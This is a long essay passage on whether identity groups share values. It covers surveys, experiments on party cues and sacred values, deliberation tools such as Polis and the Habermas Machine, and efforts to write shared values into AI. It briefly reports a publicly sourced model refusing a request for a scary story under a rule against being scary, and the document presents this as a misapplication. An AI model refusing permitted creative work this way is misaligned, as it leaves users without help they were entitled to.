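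Many Indians may think of respect as leaving other communities alone. That is compatible with living and marrying apart, so these views aren't necessarily hypocritical. An American liberal who says she respects all religions probably means something else, such as that she would be happy for her son to marry a Muslim. The Indian version resembles Kukathas's islands of mutual toleration and has the weakness Okin saw in them, since it seems to give each community a say over whom its women marry.

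About three quarters of Indian Muslims wanted to be able to take family disputes to Islamic courts, but only 30% of Indian Hindus supported this. Two communities can therefore both endorse respect for every religion but disagree about whether that respect requires separate courts.

For *Israel's Religiously Divided Society* (2016), Pew interviewed 5,601 adults in Israel in 2014 and 2015, before the war that began in October 2023. The study shows especially clearly how a question about priorities can split people who seem to agree. About three quarters of Israeli Jews said that Israel can be both a Jewish state and a democracy, including a majority of every Jewish group, from the secular to the strictly observant Haredim.

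Pew then asked what should happen if democratic principles and Jewish religious law conflict. Among secular Jews, 89% would put democracy first, while 89% of Haredim would put religious law first. Overall, 62% of Israeli Jews chose democracy.

Nearly two thirds of Arab citizens, who make up about a fifth of Israel's population, said that Israel cannot be both a Jewish state and a democracy. They were not rejecting democracy, but many presumably thought that it requires treating all citizens alike, whereas 79% of Jews said that Jews deserve preferential treatment in Israel.

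## Experiments on identity, conflict and discussion

Surveys record what people think after parties, preachers and news channels have told them where their group stands. They can't show whether two groups would agree if nobody had told them, or whether they would agree after talking to each other. Experimenters can test this by varying whether people are told their group's position and whether the groups talk. Most of these experiments are about policies, so we learn more from them about how people apply their values than about which values they hold.

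### Party endorsements

In the best-known experiment on group loyalty, reported in *Party Over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative American students a made-up newspaper report on a state's welfare plan for poor families. In one version, a family with one child would get almost $800 a month, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. In the other, it would get $250 a month, without food stamps or tuition, with benefits ending after a year and a half. No real programme was more generous than the first plan or harsher than the second. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan. For the other half, Cohen swapped the percentages.

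On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave the plan an average of 5.46 if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. The size of the payments had no direct effect on either group. Conservatives even liked the lavish plan better than the harsh one when Republicans supported both. Yet when Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinion, they put their party's views last, behind the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government.

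Liberals and conservatives may have disagreed even without party labels, so it isn't clear that party loyalty broke an agreement here. When Cohen left the parties out, liberals preferred the generous plan (4.75 against 3.31) and a group of 13 conservatives preferred the harsh one (4.57 against 3.17). But adding the labels seems to have nearly doubled the disagreement. On the generous plan, the gap between liberals and conservatives was about 1.6 points without labels and 2.8 when Democrats backed it. On the harsh plan, it was about 1.3 points without labels and 2.3 when Republicans backed it. These comparisons are rough because the averages come from separate small samples.

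Cohen's last experiment suggests how this happens. He had 49 liberal students read about a job-training programme for people on welfare. Those who read nothing about the parties rated it 4.97, and 76% of them wrote an editorial in its favour. Those who read that Democrats opposed it rated it 3.67, and 71% wrote against it. The second group had read the report just as carefully and remembered as many details, but they were more likely to assume that the jobs would be menial or badly paid. They applied the same concern for the poor differently because learning their party's position had changed what they expected the programme to do.

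All of these students had strong party loyalties, and Cohen had chosen an issue on which most people know few details. Later researchers have mostly found the same effect, but smaller. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, used positions that Donald Trump had really taken, some liberal and some conservative, and found that his supporters followed him in both directions. Jensen (2025), in *Are political parties able to influence public opinion*, found that 771 Social Democratic voters in Denmark moved left or right with their party. Neither side in America seems much more likely than the other to follow its party. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* reports four experiments, each with more than 1,200 people, and only one found conservatives clearly more likely to follow.

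*Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2021) is a better guide to the size of the effect than Cohen. Tappin and Hewitt told American adults where Trump and Barack Obama really stood on five issues, such as whether Congress should audit the central bank. Opinions moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.3 points in Cohen's job-training study. About half of the effect remained three days later among the 773 people who answered again. Even these figures may be high for politics in general, because Tappin and Hewitt picked issues on which earlier research had found noticeable effects. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, tested 70 real news articles about political proposals on 12,177 Americans, with and without the articles' references to parties. The references mostly had modest effects.

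Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments and found that telling people what a policy would do reduced the influence of party loyalty, whereas making them think harder did not. The NOMIS Foundation's summary of the study, *Policy over party*, adds that some people may use the information to guess which position suits their group, so the result doesn't prove that they judge the policy on its merits. Still, *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 issues and found that arguments persuaded people just as well when their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the other side.

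People also follow their party less on issues they care about, according to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, and less when it is clear which values a policy affects, according to *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*. Party loyalty should therefore interfere least with judgements about the flagrant wrongs in Walzer's moral minimum, and most with judgements about complicated laws that few people have read. Leaders could use loyalty to create agreement on those laws. If conservative students will accept a lavish welfare plan because Republicans support it, nearly everyone would probably accept a plan that both parties' leaders supported.

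### Offers of money for sacred values

Some commitments are much harder to change than opinions about welfare. A sacred value is one that its holders refuse to trade for money or other material goods. In laboratory studies, American students were outraged when asked to make such a trade, but often found a way to compromise if offered enough. Some psychologists therefore called these values "pseudosacred". However, the trades were unrealistic, so the students had nothing at stake.

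For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or a smaller Islamist ally. Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise on the issue they were asked about, whether land, Jerusalem, or the right of refugees to return to homes inside Israel. Some opposed it no matter how much their people would gain. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

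Each person then heard one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one of the settlers' experiments, they were:

- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, takes in no refugees, and lives beside a Palestinian state.
- The same, and the United States pays Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years.
- The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, "which is sacred to them".

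The second deal is plainly better for Israel than the first, and settlers who were not absolutists reacted to it with less anger and less support for violent resistance, while absolutists reacted with more of both. The Palestinian students showed the same split, and absolutist refugees also reacted worse to the improved offer. Absolutists also resented versions that offered no money, only a life free of war and terrorism, so the insult of taking cash from an enemy or a foreign power does not fully explain their reaction.

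The third deal gives Israel almost nothing in practice, since no refugees would have come under the first deal either, yet it calmed the absolutists. Among the Palestinian students, a symbolic concession by Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. If 16% would otherwise have felt that strongly, halving the odds lowers the figure to about 9%. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters. People didn't become more confident that the deal would work, so the concession must have mattered to them for another reason.

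The reason looks like recognition in Charles Taylor's sense. Each side wanted the other to accept its claim as legitimate. In interviews from 2006, a Hamas spokesman said that Israel should first apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, and a retired Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. The two men held incompatible values and each wanted the other side to act first, but they agreed that an opponent should give this kind of recognition. Perhaps that is a thin value they shared.

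Scott Atran, one of the researchers, writes in a 2018 Library of Social Science article that he and his colleagues have also seen material offers backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. He and the political scientist Robert Axelrod put similar questions to leaders on both sides, and argue in *Reframing Sacred Values* that negotiators can sometimes make progress by changing how they describe what is at stake. All the deals were imaginary, and a person who is less angry about a deal may still vote against it. The experiments show how to make disagreement less violent, which is valuable, but nobody in them came to share the other side's sacred value.

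### What people need to believe about another group

People may be able to live next to a group whose sacred values they reject if they trust it on other matters. In *How Moral Perceptions Influence Intergroup Tolerance*, Obeid, Argo and Ginges (2017) distinguish autonomy values, such as fairness and care for others, which concern what people owe to everyone, from binding values, such as purity or obedience to authority, which concern what members of a group owe to that group. They expected tolerance to depend mostly on autonomy values, because a Sunni can excuse Christians from fasting in Ramadan but not from being fair.

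*Group Tolerance Linked to Perceptions of Fairness and Harm* (Wereschagin, 2017) describes studies in Lebanon and Morocco. In Lebanon, 376 Christian, Sunni and Shiite undergraduates said how comfortable they would be living near and socialising with members of the other sects. Their answers depended more on how much they thought those sects cared about fairness and avoiding harm than on differences over God, purity and authority. The researchers found the same among 100 Arabs and Berbers around Casablanca, in Morocco.

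If this is right, a thin consensus on fairness could do more for peace than its content suggests, as long as groups know that it exists. But the Lebanese and Moroccan results are correlations, and students who already liked their Shiite neighbours may have thought them fair for that reason. The third study, of 362 New Yorkers, makes this more likely. People who wanted to change the law on abortion or same-sex marriage saw their opponents as further from them on fairness and harm when they thought about that issue. So conflict can be a cause of the belief that the other side is unfair, as well as a result of it.

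Nichole Argo, one of the authors, says that she could dine with, date or marry someone who worships a different God, as long as that person plays fair. The Lebanese students, who were middle-class and attended a university with members of every sect, may feel the same. But most Indians in Pew's survey wanted to stop women from marrying outside their religion, so they might accept a man of another religion with a reputation for fairness as a neighbour but not as a son-in-law.

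People on opposite sides of a conflict sometimes credit each other with good values. According to *Palestinians and Israelis believe the others*, both Muslim Palestinians and Jewish Israelis thought that belief in God made people on the other side more generous towards outsiders, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

### Correcting false beliefs about opponents

Americans tend to think worse of the other party than the facts justify, and one remedy is to tell them the facts. Joseph Mernyk, Sophia Pink and colleagues tried this in *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence* (2022), a series of studies with 4,741 people. Democrats and Republicans both overestimated their opponents' support for political violence, by 245% to 442%. A short correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their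 willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. Few people supported violence to begin with, so the absolute reductions were small. About a month later, those who had seen the correction still supported violence less than those who had not.

The largest test of this kind is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, whose results Jan Voelkel and colleagues published in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). The organisers invited academics and campaigners to submit short online treatments, chose 25, and tested them on 32,059 Americans. Nearly all made people less hostile to the other party. One of the strongest was a video based on a beer advertisement, in which strangers with opposing opinions build a bar together, discover how much they disagree, and stay for a drink. It reduced hostility by around ten points on a 100-point scale.

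Only a few treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring court rulings that go against one's own party, and those effects were smaller. One of the best treatments asked people to guess how many of their opponents would accept such practices, then showed them the true, much lower figure. The treatments that worked best against hostility were mostly different. People can evidently come to like their opponents more and still be willing to bend the rules to beat them, and that willingness is more worrying than hostility for a society that depends on shared rules.

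Most of these gains fade. *Why Depolarization Is Hard* (Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. On average, a treatment reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, about a tenth of the gap between the average American partisan's ratings of the two parties in 2020. The effect decayed within two weeks, and giving people several treatments at once or repeating them hardly helped. A single message competes with everything else that people hear about their opponents, much of it from politicians and broadcasters who gain from keeping them angry.

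Another limit is that a correction can at best inform people of a value they already share. It can't create one, and it works only when their low opinion of the other side is mistaken. For example, accurate polling on what the Haredim think should happen when democracy and religious law conflict would not reassure Israel's secular Jews.

### A weekend of discussion

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then meet in small groups with a moderator, question experts from different sides, and answer the same survey again. James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the method, ran the best-known American one, America in One Room, in Texas in September 2019. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control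 group of over 800 people answered the surveys but stayed at home.

Fishkin and colleagues report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them sharply. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% before the weekend to 40% after it. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Participants also rated the other party more than ten points warmer on a 100-point scale, a gain about as large as the one from the beer video. The control group did not shift in the same way, so the news of that month can't explain these changes.

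It is less certain how far the result applies to people who did not attend. The organisers drew their sample at random, but travelling to Texas was voluntary. Voters who think the other party is evil are more likely to decline the invitation, and so are those who can't leave a sick parent. The control group helps to show that the weekend changed those who came, but not how it would have affected those who refused.

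Participants also debated proposals, and a person can change her mind about a proposal without changing her values. A Republican may stop supporting mass removals after hearing how much they would cost or how long legal applications take, and still value the rule of law as highly as before. Cohen's students disagreed largely about what a programme would do, and good briefing papers help with that kind of disagreement. They seem less likely to resolve a dispute over whether a foetus has the moral standing of a person.

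Discussion among like-minded people can push groups further apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought about sixty people from two Colorado cities into small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). Each group contained people from only one city, either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, and had no briefing papers or experts. After talking, the liberals had become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. People within each group differed less than before and, in their own view, had reached a consensus. Anyone who wants agreement across identity groups must therefore get the groups to mix, which is much of the difficulty in a segregated society.

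Fishkin's method has had some success where the division is religious. In 2007, Robert Luskin, Ian O'Flynn and colleagues held a deliberative poll in Omagh, Northern Ireland, a town where a bomb had killed 29 people nine years earlier. Catholic and Protestant parents spent a day discussing local schools, including how far the two communities' schools should share pupils and facilities. According to *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (2014), the parents learned a good deal and came to see the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. One large advantage was that the parents all wanted good schools for their children.

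*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports a follow-up by Fishkin and colleagues with participants in America in One Room, about a year after the weekend event. The participants differed from the control group both in how they intended to vote and in how they voted. The researchers attributed this to a lasting increase in political engagement. However, people who follow politics more closely don't necessarily agree more with their opponents.

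### The Habermas Machine

Deliberative polls are expensive, and they end with a count of opinions rather than a text that everyone accepts. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built an AI system to write such texts. They named it after Jürgen Habermas and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works with groups of about five people, in these steps:

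1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to sixteen.
2. A language model drafts several statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members read the winning draft and write criticisms of it, the system produces new drafts that take these into account, and the group chooses one.

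The study involved 5,734 people in Britain. When the researchers asked other participants to write statements for the same groups, members preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. They also rated it clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements took account of objections to the first draft while still following the majority. The researchers repeated the exercise with a sample chosen to represent the British population and got similar results.

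A preference of 56% is fairly close to a tie. The human writers were ordinary people with some financial incentive to write well, and professional mediators might have beaten the machine. But a city can't hire a mediator for every five residents, so a cheap system that does about as well as an amateur could still be useful.

A harder problem is that people can agree on a text because they read it differently. Supporters of Quebec's secularism law could sign the sentence "The state should respect every religion while protecting the equal rights of all", and so could the teachers whom the law keeps out of work. A system that looks for the draft with the highest predicted approval may end up choosing vague sentences like this one, unless the people who rank the drafts dislike vagueness. They seem to dislike it somewhat, since they found the machine's statements more informative than the human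 ones. A stricter test would be to ask each member separately, after the group had endorsed a statement, how it applies to a list of cases. Similar answers would show that the members agreed on more than the wording.

The members of a group also never speak to each other. They read a draft, write to the machine, and read another draft. This spares them the quarrels and loud voices of the town meeting Jane Mansbridge described, and a shy person's objection counts as much as a confident one's. But they don't have to answer anyone, and two members may endorse the same statement for reasons they would find absurd in each other. Their agreement is a small overlapping consensus at best, and possibly just a well-written compromise.

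In a follow-up paper, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Daniel Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write criticisms on behalf of the participants. This would make it possible to consult far more people, but if only the models had criticised a statement, people's agreement with it would still be a prediction. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues consider whether such systems could ease the tension Fishkin described between mass participation, political equality and serious discussion, where pursuing each tends to make the others harder to achieve. They are hopeful but acknowledge that much of the necessary evidence is missing.

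The follow-up most relevant to identity groups is *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025), by Andrew Konya, Luke Thorburn and colleagues. It reports on the use of related methods with more than a hundred people between April and July 2024, during a war. Participants included Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They produced a set of joint statements, including demands to world leaders, each supported by at least 84% of the participants on each side. Because the organisers counted the sides separately, these figures show high agreement within each group. But every participant already worked for peace between the two peoples. The result shows that such people can agree even during a war, but not whether the settlers and refugees surveyed by Ginges and colleagues could.

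### Polis and its score

Polis is a website for finding agreement among thousands of people without a discussion. Christopher Small and colleagues, who developed it, describe it in *Polis* (2021). Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which removes the usual reward for insulting people. The software sorts participants into a few opinion groups based on how similarly they vote, and shows everyone which statements have support across the groups.

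To rank the statements, Polis first estimates how likely each group is to agree:

(number agreeing + 1) / (number voting + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 prevent a few early votes from counting too much. If only three members of a group have voted and all disagree, the estimate is 1/5 rather than zero. If nobody in the group has voted, it is 1/2.

Suppose everyone votes in two groups of 100 people. A statement with 95 supporters in the first group and 30 in the second scores 96/102 × 31/102, or about 0.29. A statement with 60 supporters in each group scores 61/102 × 61/102, or about 0.36. The second statement ranks higher, although 120 people agree with it and 125 agree with the first. Unlike a simple count, multiplication favors statements whose support is spread across the groups.

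The score is not the same as group-wise agreement, however, as a third statement shows:

| Statement | Agree in first group | Agree in second group | Total | Support in the less favourable group | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 30 | 125 | 30% | 0.29 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60% | 0.36 |
| C | 99 | 38 | 137 | 38% | 0.37 |

Statement C scores higher than B, even though most of the second group doesn't agree with it. High agreement in one group can make up for low agreement in another, within limits. If all 100 members of a group reject a statement, its score can't exceed about 0.01, so a group of that size has something close to the veto that Iris Marion Young wanted for oppressed groups. A group of three has a much weaker veto, because its unanimous rejection only divides the score by five.

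Scores also can't be compared between conversations with different numbers of groups. If 80% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.63 with two groups of 100 but 0.32 with five such groups. The second score is lower than statement B's, although B has less support in every group.

The most important difference from group-wise agreement is that Polis groups people by their votes, without using their religion or ethnicity. This avoids the question of who decides which groups deserve representation, which Young could not answer. But suppose Muslims are 3% of the participants in a conversation with 200 statements, and they vote like their neighbours on all but two, about the slaughter of animals and prayer at work. The software will scatter them among the other groups, and their objections will hardly affect the scores of those two statements, even if they all object.

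The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan in 2015, during a dispute over Uber. Participants soon divided into a group that favoured Uber and a group that wanted to restrict it. As they wrote new statements to win votes from the other side, they found some that both groups supported. About 95% of participants agreed that the government should use the occasion to push the taxi industry to improve its service. The government later adopted several of the points they agreed on. The agreement was about policy, and it was between people with different interests, few of whom would have regarded taxis as part of their identity.

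In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to say what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. They voted on almost 4,000 ideas, and more than half had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. As in Taiwan, the participants had volunteered, and people who don't follow local news or use websites like Polis were probably less likely to take part. Participants also chose the subjects, and many wrote about traffic, restaurants and medical specialists. Each new suggestion for easing traffic could add another agreement, so the share of ideas with broad support depends partly on how many people wrote about traffic rather than religion.

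## Attempts to write shared values into AI

An AI system that talks to millions of people has to respond somehow when one of them asks about abortion or headscarves, and refusing to answer is also a choice. Its developers therefore have to turn a list of values that everyone endorses into behaviour, while the drafters of a declaration can stop at the list. As the developers do this, they find out how much people agree on beyond the wording.

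### Ethics guidelines

The early attempts were lists all the same. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of guidelines for ethical AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 of them and sorted their contents into eleven principles. None of the eleven appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. Organisations that named the same principle often meant different things by it:

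| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclose the source code, the use of data, or just the fact that AI is involved |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Prevent bias, let people appeal, or share out the benefits |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Harm as discrimination, loss of privacy, or bodily injury |
| Responsibility | 60 | Developers, institutions or whole industries answer for mistakes |
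| Privacy | 47 | Protect it by technical design or by law |
| Doing good | 41 | Good for customers, for humanity, or for "all sentient creatures" |

The broad headings exaggerate the agreement. A document counted towards justice and fairness if it mentioned any of more than a dozen ideas, from equality to accessibility to legal redress, so two of the 68 documents may have shared none of them. No principle appeared in every document, but that is weak evidence of disagreement. Norway's data protection authority had no particular reason to discuss solidarity in a report on privacy, so the omission doesn't mean it opposed solidarity.

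The organisations agreed in name on about five principles, but Jobin and her colleagues found that they disagreed about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they bind and how to carry them out. It was also unclear which principle should take priority when two conflict. To remove bias, for instance, developers need larger and more varied datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. The organisations also came from a narrow range of countries. American and British bodies wrote 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies.

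Ienca and Vayena reviewed a larger set of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) and again found no principle common to all of them, and sharp disagreement about what to do in practice. Researchers who review the guidelines also disagree about which principles are core. According to *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, only the principle of justice and fairness is on every reviewer's list.

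Yet people who all want a program to be fair may be asking for incompatible things. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, discuss a result by Alexandra Chouldechova about programs that sort people into two classes, such as defendants who will commit another crime and defendants who won't. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *V* the share of flagged people who really do reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is then

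*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) / *V* × (1 − *M*).

Suppose that half of one group and a fifth of another reoffend, and that in both groups 80% of the people the program flags reoffend and it misses 20% of reoffenders. Among 100 people in the first group, it flags 40 of the 50 who reoffend and 10 of the 50 who don't, so it wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people. Among 100 people in the second, it flags 16 of the 20 who reoffend and 4 of the 80 who don't, so it wrongly flags 5%. A harmless member of the first group can reasonably call this unfair, since he is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of the second. The court can reply that flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend, which is also a kind of fairness. No program can fully meet both standards unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never errs.

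Definitions of fairness may conflict less in practice. Dai and Xiao cite a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers who allowed small differences between groups found many programs that nearly met several definitions at once. Someone still has to decide how large a difference to allow, since the word "fairness" doesn't specify a limit.

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt observed that AI ethics guidelines had settled on principles much like the four that Beauchamp and Childress proposed for medicine. But doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and they have long professional traditions, tested ways of applying the principles, and legal liability for their failures. AI developers have much less of this, so Mittelstadt warned that their agreement on principles might hide deep political and moral disagreement about what the principles require.

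Governments also made their own lists. In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, which did not then include the United States, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that covers human rights, diversity, the environment and peaceful societies. It also opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China accepted the recommendation even though it has one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, presumably because it doesn't consider its own policing to be mass surveillance.

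In later negotiations, some governments would not agree even to shared wording. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, is legally binding, but to reach agreement the negotiators exempted national security and left each state considerable freedom in how to deal with private companies. Governments had similarly joined the convention on women's rights by keeping their most sensitive subjects out of it.

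### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked the public what principles an AI should follow. It already trained its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. A model then compares pairs of possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developers use these choices to train the final system. Anthropic's employees had written the original constitution, drawing partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

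*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, produced a public version of a chatbot's constitution. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but accepted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it. The participants used Polis to vote on rules for the chatbot and suggest more. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

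Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement, and kept those that scored at least 0.723. They chose this cut-off to give the public constitution 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The cut-off is fairly demanding. Because neither rate can exceed 1, every statement that passed had an estimated support of at least 72% in both groups, and a statement equally popular in both needed 85%.

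After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. About half of the concepts in them also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. Both the public and Anthropic's staff wanted an AI that is honest, respectful and impartial, protects privacy, and doesn't encourage violence, racism or self-harm or endorse torture or slavery. The public put more weight than the staff did on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

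Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives examples of statements the researchers left out. Some were unpopular, such as that AI should have emotion or be an ordained minister. The groups were divided on two others: that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare.

Both of these statements rank values, and neither made it into the final constitution. It includes the common good, respect for human rights and respect for autonomy, but does not rank them. To get the voting started, the organisers had also suggested some rules that were more political, such as supporting democracy, correcting historical injustices, and protecting free speech even when it offends. None of these appears in the 75 principles.

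*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because a statement needed broad support in the smaller opinion group too. But Polis groups people only by how they vote. The researchers couldn't record race and, for privacy reasons, chose not to compare demographic groups at all, so their results don't show whether black Americans or Muslims accepted the 75 principles as readily as others did. The principles also depended on which public was consulted. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies, and the Americans' constitution had none.

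Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test, especially for disability. Both models' answers to opinion surveys were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, even though the public model's rules came from a cross-section of Americans. The public model was also more likely to give a direct answer when the evidence was clear. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why it wasn't, while the other model declined to give a view.

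One of the examples shows how a principle people agree on can be misapplied in a particular case. Participants had agreed that the AI should not be scary. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one, but the public model apologised and refused. The people who voted for the rule were probably worried about menacing machines, and few of them are likely to have wanted to ban scary stories.

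The researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so nobody voted on the hardest part of the constitution. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that this had still not been studied for individual principles more than a year after the experiment.

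### Judging cases instead of principles

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran a survey that avoids part of this problem. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries looked at conversations in which the best response is a matter of opinion. For each conversation, they ranked four possible responses and gave their reasons. An AI model ranked the same responses after being told to follow the Model Spec, the document OpenAI publishes to describe how its models should behave.

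The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and how to criticise pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This is evidence about how people apply values, which is scarcer than evidence about whether they agree on the wording. It suggests that people from different countries judge a fair number of cases alike.

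But the 80% figure measures how often people agreed with a company's document, and they may have agreed less with one another. Suppose Ann and Bashir each choose between two responses in the same 100 cases, and each matches the document in 80. They agree with each other in all 100 cases if they depart from the document in the same 20, but in only 60 if none of their departures overlap. OpenAI also concedes that its ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

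About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English, which excluded most of the world's population, probably the less cosmopolitan part of it. OpenAI chose the conversations and looked for preferences the participants shared, leaving their disagreements for later research. It consulted the participants but decided itself which proposals to adopt, rejecting some on principle and others as impractical. It never asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

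A much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), found more disagreement. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences among responses varied far more than the responses of 21 language models did. When people vote on drafts that all express roughly the same values, a conservative Indian and a secular Frenchwoman may pick the same one because neither has been offered what she wants. The researchers therefore had models write deliberately different responses, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons for others to train on. OpenAI had also tried to include a range of opinions among its four responses, though four responses can't cover a very wide range.

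### The companies' own rules on contested values

How an AI system handles moral disagreement still depends mostly on what its developer writes. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the company's reasons to the model. The constitution asks Claude to behave somewhat like a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. By default, Claude should give balanced information about contested political questions, avoid loaded terms, and keep its opinion on matters such as abortion to itself. This reticence applies to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even to people who won't like it.

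The word "reasonable" raises the same problem here as it does in Rawls, because someone has to decide whether a man who thinks that wives should obey their husbands is one of the reasonable people whose disagreement calls for balance. Anthropic leaves many such judgements to the model, but it also sets a short list of things that Claude must never do, whatever anyone tells it. These include helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people and producing sexual material involving children. The rules on this list prohibit flagrant wrongs, the part of morality where Walzer expected strangers to agree.

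OpenAI's approach is broadly similar. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a document that combines "background values" with explicit rules and changes with public feedback. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant should assume an objective point of view and stay neutral on moral questions, but call violations of fundamental human rights wrong. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented that version as a defence of people's freedom to explore and debate. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, this meant a user could ask for help starting a tobacco company without receiving unrequested moral advice.

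OpenAI's Model Spec includes the rule "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." OpenAI notes that people could interpret this in many ways and so rank responses differently. A Catholic and a feminist who both approve of the rule might still disagree about whether a sermon against women priests is an opinion like any other or an attack on women's equality.

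No rule could make an assistant neutral in every sense, since even a perfectly even-handed answer will help some ways of life more than others. A developer can at best choose an approximation. Dai and Xiao report that Jillian Fisher and colleagues described eight such approximations and evaluated nine models on 7,314 political questions. Refusing to answer got a perfect score for safety but a poor one for usefulness. Presenting several reasonable views was fairer but risked overwhelming the user with information.

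### Three ways to serve people who disagree

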